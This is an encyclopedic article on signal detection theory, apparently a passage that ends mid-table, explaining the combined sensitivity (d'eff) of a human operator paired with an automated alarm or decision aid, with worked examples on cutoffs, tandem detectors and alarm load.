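# The combined sensitivity of a human operator and an automated decision aid (d'eff)

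## Signal detection with one detector and with two in sequence

The combined sensitivity of a human operator and an automated decision aid, written d'eff, measures how well the two together distinguish the presence of something from its absence. The aid is an automated detector that examines a case and reports to the operator. For example, it might be software that marks a suspicious shape in the X-ray image of a suitcase. The operator sees the report, has some evidence of their own, and makes the final decision. To compute d'eff, an analyst treats the pair as one detector and calculates how sensitive that detector would have to be to produce the same record of right and wrong answers.

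The measure belongs to signal detection theory, the mathematics of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory in its present form in the 1940s and 1950s. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces its central idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that how heavy a weight feels varies from one lift to the next because of random noise in the nervous system. Someone who compares 20 grams with 18 grams will sometimes pick the lighter weight as the heavier, and on Fechner's account they do so because it felt heavier that time, not because they guessed.

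### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The theory assumes that either a signal is present (a weapon in the suitcase, a tumour in the mammogram) or there is only noise. The detector, whether person or machine, sums up the strength of its evidence in a single number. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps, sees a faint outline, smells a trace of perfume, and combines these into one impression of how likely it is that somebody is there. The number varies from case to case, even when the true state is the same. The numbers from noise cases form one distribution, and those from signal cases form another with a higher mean. The detector makes errors because the two distributions overlap.

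Both distributions are usually assumed to be normal (bell-shaped) with the same variance. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is then the distance between their means in standard deviations. It is convenient to put the zero of the evidence scale midway between the means, so that the noise mean is −d'/2 and the signal mean is +d'/2.

The detector compares the evidence, a number, with a cutoff, c. It answers "signal" if the evidence is above c and "no signal" if it is below. Four outcomes are possible.

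| | Answer "signal" | Answer "no signal" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present | hit | miss |
| Noise only | false alarm | correct rejection |

Each row adds up to 100%, so two figures describe the whole table: the hit rate, which is the share of signals that get the answer "signal", and the false alarm rate, which is the share of noise cases that get the same answer. If Φ(x) stands for the part of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

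hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

A detector with d' = 1 and a cutoff at the midpoint, c = 0, has a hit rate of Φ(0.5), or 69%, and a false alarm rate of Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If the cutoff moves up to 1, the detector becomes stricter and the rates fall to 31% and 7%. If it moves down to −1, they rise to 93% and 69%. d' is 1 at all three cutoffs because the distributions have not moved.

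The calculation also runs backwards, which is how researchers measure sensitivity in practice. Write z for the inverse of Φ, the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal scale. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

and the cutoff is minus the average of the same two z values. For the detector above, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) about −0.5, which gives back d' = 1 and c = 0.

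Percent correct mixes ability with willingness to say yes, so using it to compare aids or operators can easily mislead. Wixted gives the example of two people taking a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, for 84% correct overall. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also accepts 50% of the new ones, for 74% correct. Both have a d' of about 2, but the second person has a lower cutoff and says "old" on much weaker evidence.

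### β and the ROC curve

A cutoff can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, β. This is the height of the signal distribution at the cutoff divided by the height of the noise distribution there, so it tells how many times likelier evidence of exactly that strength is under signal than under noise. At the midpoint the two curves cross and β is 1. For equal-variance normal distributions the formula for the bell curve reduces to

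ln β = c × d'

With d' = 1, a cutoff of 1 corresponds to a β of about 2.7 and a cutoff of −1 to a β of about 0.37.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cutoff moves from very high to very low. It starts in the corner where the detector never answers "signal" and ends in the corner where it always does. A detector with no sensitivity has equal hit and false alarm rates at every cutoff, so its curve is the diagonal. As d' grows, the curve bows further towards the upper left, where the hit rate is high and the false alarm rate is low. The slope of the curve at any point equals β at that point.

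Papastavrou and Athans (1992), in *On optimal distributed decision architectures in a hypothesis testing environment*, call one detector better than another if its ROC curve is never lower and is somewhere higher. If the curves cross, neither detector is better in this sense, and the choice depends on the false alarm rate one will tolerate. Under the equal-variance normal assumption, curves with different d' meet only at the corners, so d' alone ranks the detectors. If signal cases vary more than noise cases, curves can cross, and the d' calculated from a single pair of hit and false alarm rates changes with the cutoff.

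### Priors, payoffs and the best cutoff

Sensitivity limits what a detector can do, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff. The best choice depends on how common signals are and on what each outcome is worth. Landy derives it by comparing expected values. Given some piece of evidence, the answer "signal" is worth the value of a hit times the probability that a signal is there, plus the value of a false alarm times the probability that it is not. The answer "no signal" has a similar sum made of misses and correct rejections. Whoever wants the highest average return answers "signal" whenever that answer has the larger sum. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a condition on the likelihood ratio, which must exceed

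β* = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

Here P is the prior probability, the share of cases of each kind before anyone looks at the evidence, and V is the value of an outcome, negative for a loss. The best cutoff follows from the relation between β and c:

c* = ln β* / d'

(Some texts, Landy's among them, measure the cutoff from the mean of the noise distribution, which adds d'/2 to it.)

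*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses a case in which signals and noise are equally common and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. β* is then 0.5, and with d' = 1 the best cutoff is −0.69, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 2, and there are 1,000 cases, 500 of each kind. A cutoff at the midpoint produces about 154 misses and 154 false alarms, at a total cost of 463. The lower cutoff produces more errors, about 58 misses and 288 false alarms, but the total cost falls to 405 because fewer of the errors are misses.

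Rare signals have the opposite effect. If one case in a hundred holds a signal and all errors cost the same, β* is 99. For d' = 1 the best cutoff is then 4.6, and the detector catches only about two signals in 100,000. When evidence is this weak and signals are this rare, an alarm is almost always wrong, so the detector makes the fewest errors by almost never raising one. A detector with d' = 3 has the same β* but needs a cutoff of only 1.5, at which it catches about half the signals, with about one false alarm per 800 noise cases. If a miss instead costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, payoffs and priors cancel, β* returns to 1 and the cutoff returns to the midpoint.

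Baggage screeners and radiologists are in roughly this position. Bombs and tumours are rare, which favours a high cutoff, but the harm from missing one favours a low cutoff. The formula gives a cutoff that balances the two, provided someone can assign values to the outcomes. Landy notes that people who have to find this balance themselves do it badly when signals make up far more or far less than half of the cases.

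### Two detectors: parallel and tandem

Engineers who design sensor networks have studied two basic ways of combining a pair of detectors. In a parallel arrangement, each detector examines the case separately and sends its verdict to a fusion centre, which has no evidence of its own and only applies a rule to the verdicts. In a tandem arrangement, one detector sends its output to a second, which also has its own observation of the case and makes the final decision. An aid that reports to an operator forms a tandem in which the operator is the second detector.

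If the fusion centre in a parallel pair receives only yes-or-no verdicts, it can answer "signal" either when both detectors do or when at least one does. Suppose each detector has 69% hits and 31% false alarms, and their evidence varies independently once the true state is fixed. Requiring both verdicts gives the pair 48% hits and 10% false alarms, while requiring only one gives 90% hits and 52% false alarms. Correlated evidence would change these figures. Both rules give a "signal" verdict the same weight whether the detector was nearly certain or its evidence barely passed the cutoff.

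A tandem avoids part of this loss because the last detector can take into account how strong its own evidence is. Papastavrou and Athans give a short proof that an optimally run tandem of two detectors is never worse than the parallel arrangement. In the proof, the first detector of the tandem uses the same rule as it would in the best possible parallel pair. The last detector computes the verdict it would have sent to the fusion centre, then applies the fusion centre's rule to the two verdicts. This tandem gives the same answer as the parallel pair in every case, so the best tandem, which can use the last detector's evidence more finely, performs at least as well. The result holds for any priors and payoffs, and whichever detector comes first.

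The proof applies only to a tandem that is optimally run, and a tandem of real people can fall well short of what the arrangement permits. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared people who received advice from an AI system with a scheme in which one person and the AI judged independently and a second person broke ties. The independent scheme was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The people with advice used it poorly, switching to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right. This result doesn't contradict the proof, because the independent scheme brought in a second person for between 22% and 49% of cases.

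The guarantee also holds only for two detectors. Papastavrou and Athans found that with three, even identical ones, the best structure can depend on priors and payoffs. With many detectors, a parallel network does better than a tandem, in which each detector passes its verdict to the next. *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* (Tarighati and Jaldén, 2014) reviews results showing that the error of a parallel network falls exponentially as detectors are added, while that of a tandem always falls more slowly.

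*Interactive Distributed Detection* (Akofor and Chen, 2013) analyzes a tandem in which the final detector sends a preliminary yes or no to its partner before the partner answers. This extra message can never hurt an optimal pair, which can ignore it, and it sometimes helps when the amount of evidence is fixed. As independent observations accumulate, however, the errors shrink no faster than in the ordinary one-way tandem.

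### Which detector should decide last?

It is not always best for the better detector to make the final decision. Papastavrou and Athans showed this with a counterexample in which the evidence takes only a few distinct values, so each detector has only a few useful settings.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate, worse detector | Hit rate, better detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 51% |
| 20% | 60% (by mixing its other settings at random) | 70% |
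| 50% | 90% | 91% |

Suppose signals and noise are equally common and all errors are equally serious. The better detector goes first, at its 20% setting. The worse one then decides, with a lenient setting (90% hits, 50% false alarms) after the message "signal" and a strict one (50% and 10%) after "no signal". The team's hit rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%, its false alarm rate is 18%, and it errs in 20% of cases. With the better detector last, the best the team can do is 80.5% hits and 23% false alarms, an error rate of 21.25%. As the table shows, the better detector has a real advantage only at the middle setting, which it uses on every case when it goes first. The last detector needs a strict and a lenient setting, and at those settings the worse detector is almost as good.

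The preference for placing the better detector first is easily reversed. When signals make up about 71% of cases, which lowers β* to 0.4, placing the better detector last gives fewer errors, 17.9% against 18.3%. Placing it last is also better, even at equal odds, if the first detector may send three messages instead of two, because the worse detector can then pass on everything it observed. Papastavrou and Athans expected more messages to favour placing the better detector first, and called this result counterintuitive. In another of their examples, the wrong order can multiply the error rate by an arbitrarily large factor, but only as the error rate itself approaches zero.

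For independent normal evidence with equal variance, putting the better detector last seems to be right and is a sound working rule, though nobody in this literature has proved it. Papastavrou and Athans found in numerical work that the better detector should always decide last, but they could not work through the integrals needed for a proof. Akofor (2016), in *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection*, reached the same conclusion by computation for normal evidence that is independent or weakly correlated. When the signal itself varies at random and both detectors observe it, their evidence is correlated. Song, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Performance Analysis of Communication Direction for Two-Sensor Tandem Binary Decision System*, proved that sending the message from the noisier sensor to the cleaner one is then not always better. Akofor objects that earlier analyses of this model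 assumed a rule for the first detector instead of finding the best one, but leaves strong correlation to later work, so the best order in that case is still an open question.

Designers of human-machine systems can seldom choose to put the more sensitive detector last. As Berger and colleagues point out, a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility, and the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. The person therefore decides last even when the aid is more sensitive, and the numerical evidence suggests that this order gives the pair lower combined sensitivity than the reverse.

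### Binary and graded aids

The form of the aid's output also matters. A binary aid reports only yes or no, as an alarm does by sounding or staying silent. A graded aid reports how strong its evidence is, either on a scale of a few levels or as a probability. Both kinds are in use. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues collected, AI advice came as a choice alone, a choice with a level of confidence, or a probability.

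A binary aid discards information. Suppose an aid with d' = 1 has its cutoff at the midpoint. Its evidence on one suitcase is 0.1 above the cutoff, a value only 1.1 times as likely under signal as under noise. Its evidence on another is 2.5 above the cutoff, which is 12 times as likely under signal, but the alarm sounds the same for both. The operator can infer only the average strength of an alarm, which is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.69/0.31 or about 2.2. This average overstates the evidence for a signal in the first suitcase and greatly understates it in the second. A graded aid with a fine enough scale would pass on all its evidence, and an ideal operator could then combine it with their own as if one detector had made both observations.

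Scales between these extremes recover part of the loss. Tarighati and Jaldén designed tandems whose members could send more than two messages, and in their numerical tests the error probability dropped markedly as the number of possible messages grew. They also cite earlier work on two sensors, in which giving the first sensor four possible messages instead of two brought a significant improvement.

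## The alerted monitor: defining the combined sensitivity

In a power plant control room, automatic equipment compares readings with preset limits and raises an alarm when one goes out of range. An operator then checks the instruments, judges whether anything is wrong, and acts. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, called a person in this role an alerted monitor, and found the same role on airliner flight decks and in automated factories. They modelled the automated aid and the operator as two detectors in tandem. The aid decides from its current inputs and its programmed expectations of normal operation. Once alerted, the operator may analyse the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and take further action. Both detectors receive input from noisy channels, and some of the noise is common to both.

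Designers at the time usually judged the aid by itself and chose the cutoff that gave it the best hit and false alarm rates. Later the same year, in the article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods made a similar complaint about expert systems, programs that offered a diagnosis for a person to accept or override. Their builders asked whether the program's answers were usually correct. Woods wanted them to assess the person and the program together, and to call the combination effective only if it did better than either could alone.

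That comparison needs one scale for the aid, the operator and the pair. Signal detection theory provides it because the same measures apply to a person, a machine or both together, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. A later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), also builds on the two-detector description to estimate how much responsibility for an outcome rests with the human.

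### The definition and its five variables

Meyer and Kuchar write d'eff, the sensitivity of the equivalent single detector, as a function of five variables:

d'eff = f(d'A, d'H, cA, cH, rAH)

The aid's sensitivity, d'A, limits how much the operator can learn from its report. At d'A = 0 the alarm sounds equally often with and without a signal, so an operator who understood this would ignore it. The operator's own sensitivity, d'H, limits how much he or she can learn by looking. The model uses a single value of d'H, but people may have more than one. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which operators seemed to work on two different ROC curves, one when an alert was present and another when it was absent. This may be because an alert makes people look more carefully.

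The aid's cutoff, cA, determines how often the alarm sounds and how strong the evidence is from an alarm or from silence. A low cutoff produces many alarms, each of which is weak evidence of a signal, and makes silence strong evidence that there is no signal. The operator's cutoff, cH, stands for two contingent cutoffs, a lower one used after an alarm and a higher one used after silence.

The last variable, rAH, is the correlation between the operator's evidence and the aid's when the true state is held fixed. If the operator checks an alarm by reading the same faulty gauge that set it off, both make the same mistake, and the check adds little. The examples below assume a correlation of zero, which overstates the pair's combined sensitivity.

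The function does not include priors or payoffs, which affect d'eff only through the cutoffs people choose in response to them. Workload is not in the function either, although it can change both d'H and cH.

### The calculation

*Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology experiment, gives the formulas for independent evidence and credits Robinson and Sorkin (1985) with the idea of contingent cutoffs. In what follows, HA and FA are the aid's hit and false alarm rates, and c+ and c− are the operator's cutoffs after an alarm and after silence.

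1. Find the aid's rates from its sensitivity and cutoff: HA = Φ(d'A/2 − cA) and FA = Φ(−d'A/2 − cA).
2. Find the operator's rates after an alarm, H+ = Φ(d'H/2 − c+) and F+ = Φ(−d'H/2 − c+). Do the same with c− to get the rates after silence, H− and F−.
3. Mix the operator's rates in proportion to how often each situation arises: hits = HA × H+ + (1 − HA) × H−, and false alarms = FA × F+ + (1 − FA) × F−.
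4. Convert the result to a sensitivity: d'eff = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

Independence matters in the third step. A share HA of signal cases reaches the operator with an alarm, and the rest arrive without one. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the signal cases that set off the alarm are no easier for the operator to recognise than those that do not.

In Meyer and Kuchar's earlier example, a miss costs 2, a false alarm costs 1, and an operator with d' = 1 has a best cutoff of −0.69 when working alone. Suppose the operator now has an aid that also has d' = 1, with a cutoff of −0.3. The aid's hit rate (HA) is 79% and its false alarm rate (FA) is 42%. By Bayes' rule, the operator's best β after an alarm is multiplied by FA/HA, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.27 and moves the best cutoff to −1.32. When there is no alarm, the original β is multiplied by (1 − FA)/(1 − HA), which raises it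 to 1.37 and moves the best cutoff to 0.31.

| Share of cases | Signal present | Noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | 79% | 42% |
| Operator answers "signal" after an alarm | 97% | 79% |
| Operator answers "signal" after silence | 57% | 21% |
| Pair answers "signal" | 88% | 45% |

The bottom row comes from the third step. The hit rate is 0.79 × 0.97 + 0.21 × 0.57, and the false-alarm rate is 0.42 × 0.79 + 0.58 × 0.21. Their z values are 1.19 and −0.11, so d'eff is 1.30. Per 1,000 cases, the pair has 59 misses and 227 false alarms, at a cost of 345. The operator alone had 58 misses and 288 false alarms, at a cost of 405. At these cutoffs, the benefit comes entirely from fewer false alarms.

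If the operator repeats whatever the aid reports, d'eff equals d'A, and if the operator ignores it, d'eff equals d'H. Woods feared that expert systems would push people to one of these extremes. Someone who is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject a finished solution may always find reasons to reject it, or may never dare to override it.

### Looking only after an alarm

An operator with other work to do may leave the instruments alone until an alarm sounds. In the formulas, silence then always leads to the answer "no signal", so H− and F− are zero and only the first half of each mixture remains:

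hits = HA × H+

false alarms = FA × F+

Suppose d'A = d'H = 1 and both cutoffs are at the midpoint. The pair reports a signal only when both detectors do, so it has the same rates as the parallel pair with that rule, 48% hits and 9.5% false alarms. This gives a d'eff of about 1.25 (1.26 if calculated from the rounded percentages). If the operator also examined the cases on which the aid is silent, using the best contingent cutoffs for equal priors and equal costs, d'eff would be 1.30. When half the cases hold signals, the aid is silent on half of all cases, so the operator saves half the work and loses only about 0.05 in d'eff.

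The pair's hit rate cannot exceed the aid's 69%, because the operator can turn an alarm into a "no signal" but never sees the faults that the aid missed. Better instruments or more training for the operator would not raise that limit. Lowering the aid's cutoff to −0.5 raises it to 84%, but also raises the aid's false alarm rate to 50%. With the operator's cutoff still at the midpoint, the pair now has 58% hits and 15% false alarms. d'eff is almost unchanged at about 1.22, although the pair finds ten more faults in every hundred.

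### The aid's best cutoff and the pair's

Sorkin and Woods found that the best cutoff for the aid alone does not give the best performance for the pair. The table below shows why, using the costs and the 1,000 cases from Meyer and Kuchar's example. Both detectors have d' = 1, and in each row the operator uses the best cutoff for the aid's setting. The costs in the table were calculated from unrounded figures.

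| Operator's strategy | Aid's cutoff | Operator's cutoff | Misses | False alarms | Cost | d'eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the aid | none | −0.69 | 58 | 288 | 405 | 1.00 |
| Checks alarms only | 0 | −1.50 | 162 | 130 | 454 | 1.10 |
| Checks alarms only | −0.69 | −1.12 | 81 | 211 | 374 | 1.18 |
| Checks alarms only | −1.00 | −1.00 | 65 | 239 | 368 | 1.19 |
| Checks every case | −0.30 | −1.32 or 0.31 | 59 | 227 | 345 | 1.30 |

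With these payoffs, the best cutoff for an aid that works alone is −0.69. A cutoff of −1.00 is better when an operator checks the aid's alarms, because the operator can reject a false alarm but nobody will notice a miss. But the difference in cost is small, 374 against 368.

Sorkin and Woods also found that performance depends heavily, and with larger differences, on how the aid's cutoff interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy. Moving the cutoff from 0 to −1 reduces the cost from 454 to 368 if the operator checks only alarms, but raises it from 347 to 358 if the operator checks every case. A designer therefore cannot tell which cutoff is better without knowing which strategy the operators follow.

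They also warned that a pair may be able to reach only a narrow range of hit and error rates. This can happen when the operator checks only the alarms. If the aid has d' = 1 and its cutoff is at the midpoint, the pair will have at most 69% hits, whatever cutoff the operator chooses. To catch 90% of a plant's faults, the same aid would need a cutoff of −0.78 or lower, where it raises an alarm in at least 61% of normal cases. The cutoff would have to be lower still if the operator dismissed any real faults.

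The ceiling does not apply to an operator who examines every case, but a strongly biased aid is of little use to that operator too. Woods, summing up the work with Sorkin and the parallel work by Robinson and Sorkin, wrote that the aid's evidence loses value rapidly when the aid is biased towards or against reporting an event, even if the aid alone is a sensitive detector. If the aid's cutoff drops to −1.5 while d'A stays at 1, the alarm sounds for 98% of signals and 84% of noise cases, so it is only 1.16 times as likely when a signal is present. With equal priors and costs, and the operator's cutoffs again at their best, d'eff falls from 1.30 to 1.11. Silence is now strong evidence that there is no signal, but it is too rare to help much. Woods concluded that the aid's output is better treated as testimony, to be weighed with other evidence, than as a solution to accept or reject.

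### Alarm load

In all these examples, the operator's sensitivity stays the same no matter how often the alarm sounds. Sorkin and Woods did not think designers could count on this. They expected large gains from adjusting the aid to the operator's workload. Since adjusting the cutoff alone produced only a small gain in the alarms-only example, much of the improvement probably has to come from workload.

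Suppose one check in a hundred involves a real fault. With d'A = 1 and the cutoff at the midpoint, the aid raises 312 alarms per 1,000 checks. Lowering the cutoff to −0.5 increases this to 503 alarms but detects only one or two more of the ten real faults. If the extra alarms leave the operator so little time for each that d'H falls from 1 to 0.5, an alarms-only pair with the operator's cutoff at the midpoint has 50% hits and 20% false alarms. Its d'eff is 0.85, lower than the sensitivity of 1 that either the aid or an unhurried operator would have alone.

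This can happen in nuclear control rooms. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2000 technical report *Advanced Alarm Systems* describes the control room as an alerted-monitor system in which nuisance alarms, false alarms and alarm density strongly affect the operator's sensitivity. Designers often set alarm limits to catch as many disturbances as possible. Operators can lose confidence in the system because of the resulting false alarms, and they then demand stronger evidence before acting. If designers lower the aid's cutoff to −1, it catches 93% of faults. But if operators respond by raising the cutoff they use after an alarm to 1, an alarms-only pair catches just 29%, compared with 48% when both cutoffs are at the midpoint.

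Many designers aimed to cut the number of alarms during a major disturbance by a fixed proportion, such as half. The Commission's report warns that this may bring no noticeable improvement, because the remaining alarms can still be more than a person can process. It left the question of how best to fit the alarm limits to the operator for further research.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports a stricter conclusion from the 1985 analysis, that the pair may outperform the person only when the aid's false alarm rate is relatively low. This cannot be true of every operator, since in the calculations above the pair kept a small advantage in sensitivity even when the aid had 84% false alarms, because d'H stayed at 1 and the operator gave each alarm the correct weight. The conclusion is plausible for operators who tire, hurry or stop believing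 the alarm (the cry-wolf effect). Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually accept that risk because they assume a missed event is worse than a false alarm. In their experiments, lowering the cutoff of the cockpit traffic alert raised its hit rate from 78% to 91% and its false alarm rate from 29% to 47%.

### d'eff as an imperfect index

A single equal-variance normal detector has the same d' at every cutoff, so an experimenter can estimate ability separately from bias, as Landy puts it. For an operator and aid together, the two can be separated only partly. Meyer and Kuchar calculate d'eff from one hit rate and one false alarm rate, as if a simple normal detector had produced them. The following figures are for an alarms-only pair with d'A = d'H = 1 and the aid fixed at the midpoint, so only the operator's cutoff changes.

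| Operator's cutoff after an alarm | Hits | False alarms | d'eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alarm | 69% | 31% | 1.00 |
| −1 | 65% | 21% | 1.17 |
| 0 | 48% | 9.5% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 21% | 2.1% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 1.21 |

The pair has the same information in every row. An analyst comparing a lenient crew with a strict one might conclude that the strict crew had better eyesight or instruments, when the crews differed only in their cutoff.

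d'eff still drifts when the operator examines every case, but less. The aid's report shifts the operator's evidence by one of two fixed amounts, up after an alarm and down after silence. The combined evidence therefore follows a mixture of two normal distributions for noise cases and another such mixture for signal cases. Neither mixture is itself normal, so the pair's ROC curve doesn't quite match that of any single normal detector. With the aid at the midpoint and equal costs, d'eff is 1.30. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the operator's best cutoffs move far down and d'eff drops to 1.20.

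A single pair of rates can mislead about an aid as well. Wickens and Colcombe tested an alert with a middle level that meant "maybe". If only the full warning counts as an alarm, the alert caught 64% of conflicts with a false alarm rate of 19%, which gives a d' of 1.22. If "maybe" counts too, the rates are 85% and 50%, and d' is 1.04. The alert classified only 83 events, and reclassifying about three of them would close the gap, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

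A more serious problem is that d'eff does not reflect the ceiling on hits. In the cost table, the alarms-only pair with its aid at the midpoint has a higher d'eff than the unaided operator (1.10 against 1.00), yet it also has a higher cost (454 against 405). The pair cannot catch 90% of signals by lowering its cutoff, as a single detector with d' = 1.10 could. If the operator checking the alarms were infallible, the pair would have no false alarms and an infinite d'eff, but it would still miss 31% of the faults.

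d'eff is a reasonable guide for comparing designs when the operator examines every case and the designs have similar false alarm rates. When the operator looks only after an alarm, the comparison also needs the hit and false alarm rates, and if the errors can be given values, expected cost is the better measure.

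## The best result possible with a yes-or-no aid

Meyer and Kuchar computed d'eff*, the highest sensitivity an operator and an aid can reach together if the operator uses the aid perfectly, for many combinations of d'A and d'H. Someone deciding whether to buy an aid can use this limit to see how much it could add. An aid and an operator who each have d' = 1 can reach about 1.3 together. When one is much better than the other, the pair hardly improves on the better one, and an operator who gives the aid the wrong weight can do worse than the better one alone.

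### Six assumptions

Meyer and Kuchar simplify the problem in six ways:

1. The operator and the organisation put the same values on the outcomes.
2. The value of an outcome does not depend on whether the aid raised an alarm.
3. Signal and noise evidence follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, and an alarm does not change them.
4. Events are independent over time.
5. The operator's evidence and the aid's evidence are uncorrelated when the true state is held fixed.
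6. Every decision is a choice between two categories.

Real workplaces violate most of these assumptions. A screener who would be fired for missing a weapon but hears no complaints about a slow queue values the outcomes differently from the airport. An operator may be blamed more for dismissing a true alarm than for missing a fault that the aid also missed, in which case the penalty for a miss depends on what the aid reported. In a plant, one broken pump can set off dozens of alarms within a minute, and those events are not independent.

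The third assumption means that an alarm changes the operator's willingness to say "signal" but not how well he or she sees or hears. Kinchla, Townsend and colleagues, in *Influence of Correlated Visual Cues on Auditory Signal Detection*, tested a model with the same assumption. Their subjects listened for a sound while a visual cue partly predicted whether it would come. In the model, subjects develop a separate response bias for each cue, and their sensitivity stays the same. The two experiments broadly supported the model, although the learning seemed more complex than it allowed. The two ROC curves in Papastavrou and Lehto's experiment are evidence against the assumption.

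Because of the fifth assumption, Meyer and Kuchar consider their own estimates probably too high.

### Deriving the contingent cutoffs

The operator's part of the calculation comes from Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 contingent criterion model. Bartlett and McCarley write in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017) that this model has become the most common account of how people use a binary aid.

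Both contingent cutoffs follow from the rule for a single detector, in which β* is the odds of noise against signal multiplied by the payoff ratio. After an alarm the payoffs are the same but the odds have changed. With HA and FA again standing for the aid's hit and false alarm rates, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

P(noise | alarm) / P(signal | alarm) = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × FA / HA

The same step for silence uses the rates at which the aid stays quiet. Substituting the new odds into the rule gives the two contingent values of β:

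β+ = β* × FA / HA

β− = β* × (1 − FA) / (1 − HA)

This works because the likelihood ratios of the two sources multiply when the sources are independent. If an alarm is 2.2 times as likely with a signal as without one, it contributes a factor of 2.2, and the operator's own evidence only has to contribute the rest of the ratio needed to report a signal.

In logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, where the aid's cutoff is −0.3, the operator's best ln β without the aid is −0.693. An alarm lowers it by 0.628, to −1.321, and silence raises it by 1.006, to 0.313. These three numbers are values of ln β. Meyer and Kuchar call them cutoffs, but the two are equal only because the operator in the example has d' = 1. An operator with d' = 2 would need the same values of ln β, but the contingent cutoffs would be half as far from the midpoint, at −0.66 and 0.16.

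The distance between the two values of ln β is 1.63, and it depends on nothing but the aid:

Δ ln β* = ln(HA / FA) + ln[(1 − FA) / (1 − HA)]

Meyer and Kuchar credit this result to Murrell (1977). Neither term depends on the payoffs, the share of signals or the operator's skill. A useless aid has equal hit and false alarm rates, so the best shift is zero. As an aid approaches perfection, the best shift grows without limit, and the operator should eventually just repeat the aid's answer.

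An alarm lowers the operator's best cutoff, but that cutoff can still be very high. Suppose that one case in a hundred contains a signal, all errors are equally serious, and the aid has d' = 1 with its cutoff at the midpoint. An alarm then raises the probability of a signal from 1% to only 2.2%. The operator's best β falls from 99 to 44, so the operator should still say "no signal" unless the evidence for one is very strong.

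### One pair worked through

In the simplest case, d'A = d'H = 1, signals and noise are equally common, all errors are equally serious, and the aid's cutoff is at the midpoint. The aid's hit rate is 69.1% and its false alarm rate is 30.9%, so HA/FA is 2.24, and ln 2.24 is 0.81. The best β for the operator alone is 1, and ln 1 is 0. The contingent cutoffs are therefore −0.81 after an alarm and +0.81 when there is none.

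| Share of cases | Signal present | Noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Operator answers "signal" after an alarm | 90.4% | 62.1% |
| Operator answers "signal" after silence | 37.9% | 9.6% |
| Pair answers "signal" | 74.2% | 25.8% |

The z values in the last row are 0.65 and −0.65, so d'eff is 1.30. The pair is right in 74.2% of cases, while either detector alone is right in 69.1%. If the aid could pass on all its evidence instead of a yes or no, the highest possible d'eff would be 1.41.

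The two cutoffs divide the operator's evidence into three ranges. The operator answers "signal" above 0.81 and "no signal" below −0.81, regardless of what the aid reports, and adopts the aid's answer in between. The evidence falls in this middle range in 52% of cases. Deferring to the aid there improves accuracy because the aid is right 69% of the time, while the operator's own best guess would be right only 59% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, the operator's evidence is strong, and following it gives the right answer 80% of the time.

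Berger and colleagues describe advice-taking with a formula that can be used to illustrate the same point. A person who gets advice from an AI system is right in three situations: both were right initially, the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or the person was wrong and accepted right advice. In the present example, these make up 47.8%, 11.7% and 14.7% of cases, which add up to 74.2%. To reach this total, the operator has to accept the aid's answer in 69% of the disagreements in which the aid is right, which means also accepting it in 45% of those in which it is wrong.

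So far the aid's cutoff has been a given. To find d'eff*, Meyer and Kuchar repeated the whole calculation for one setting of the aid after another, working out the operator's best cutoffs afresh each time, and kept the highest d'eff. Papastavrou and Athans give a condition that the best setting for the whole pair must meet. If H+ and F+ are the operator's hit and false alarm rates after an alarm, and H− and F− those after silence, then the aid's β should be

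βA = β* × (F+ − F−) / (H+ − H−)

The differences in this formula are the shares of noise and signal cases in which the operator's answer depends on the aid. Only these cases should count in choosing the aid's cutoff, because the aid's mistakes do no harm when the operator would have ignored it. Here both differences are 52%, so their ratio is 1 and the aid's cutoff stays at the midpoint. In general, the aid's cutoff depends on the operator's two cutoffs and they depend on the aid's, so all three must be calculated together.

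### When one detector is better than the other

Meyer and Kuchar also report that an operator with d' = 1 has a d'eff* of about 1.08 with a weaker aid (d' = 0.5) and about 2.06 with a stronger one (d' = 2). The table lists these values with the share of right answers, again for even odds and equal costs.

| Aid's d' | Contingent cutoffs | Operator follows the aid in | d'eff* | Pair correct | Better detector alone |
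|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 and 0.40 | 28% of cases | 1.08 | 70.5% | 69.1% |
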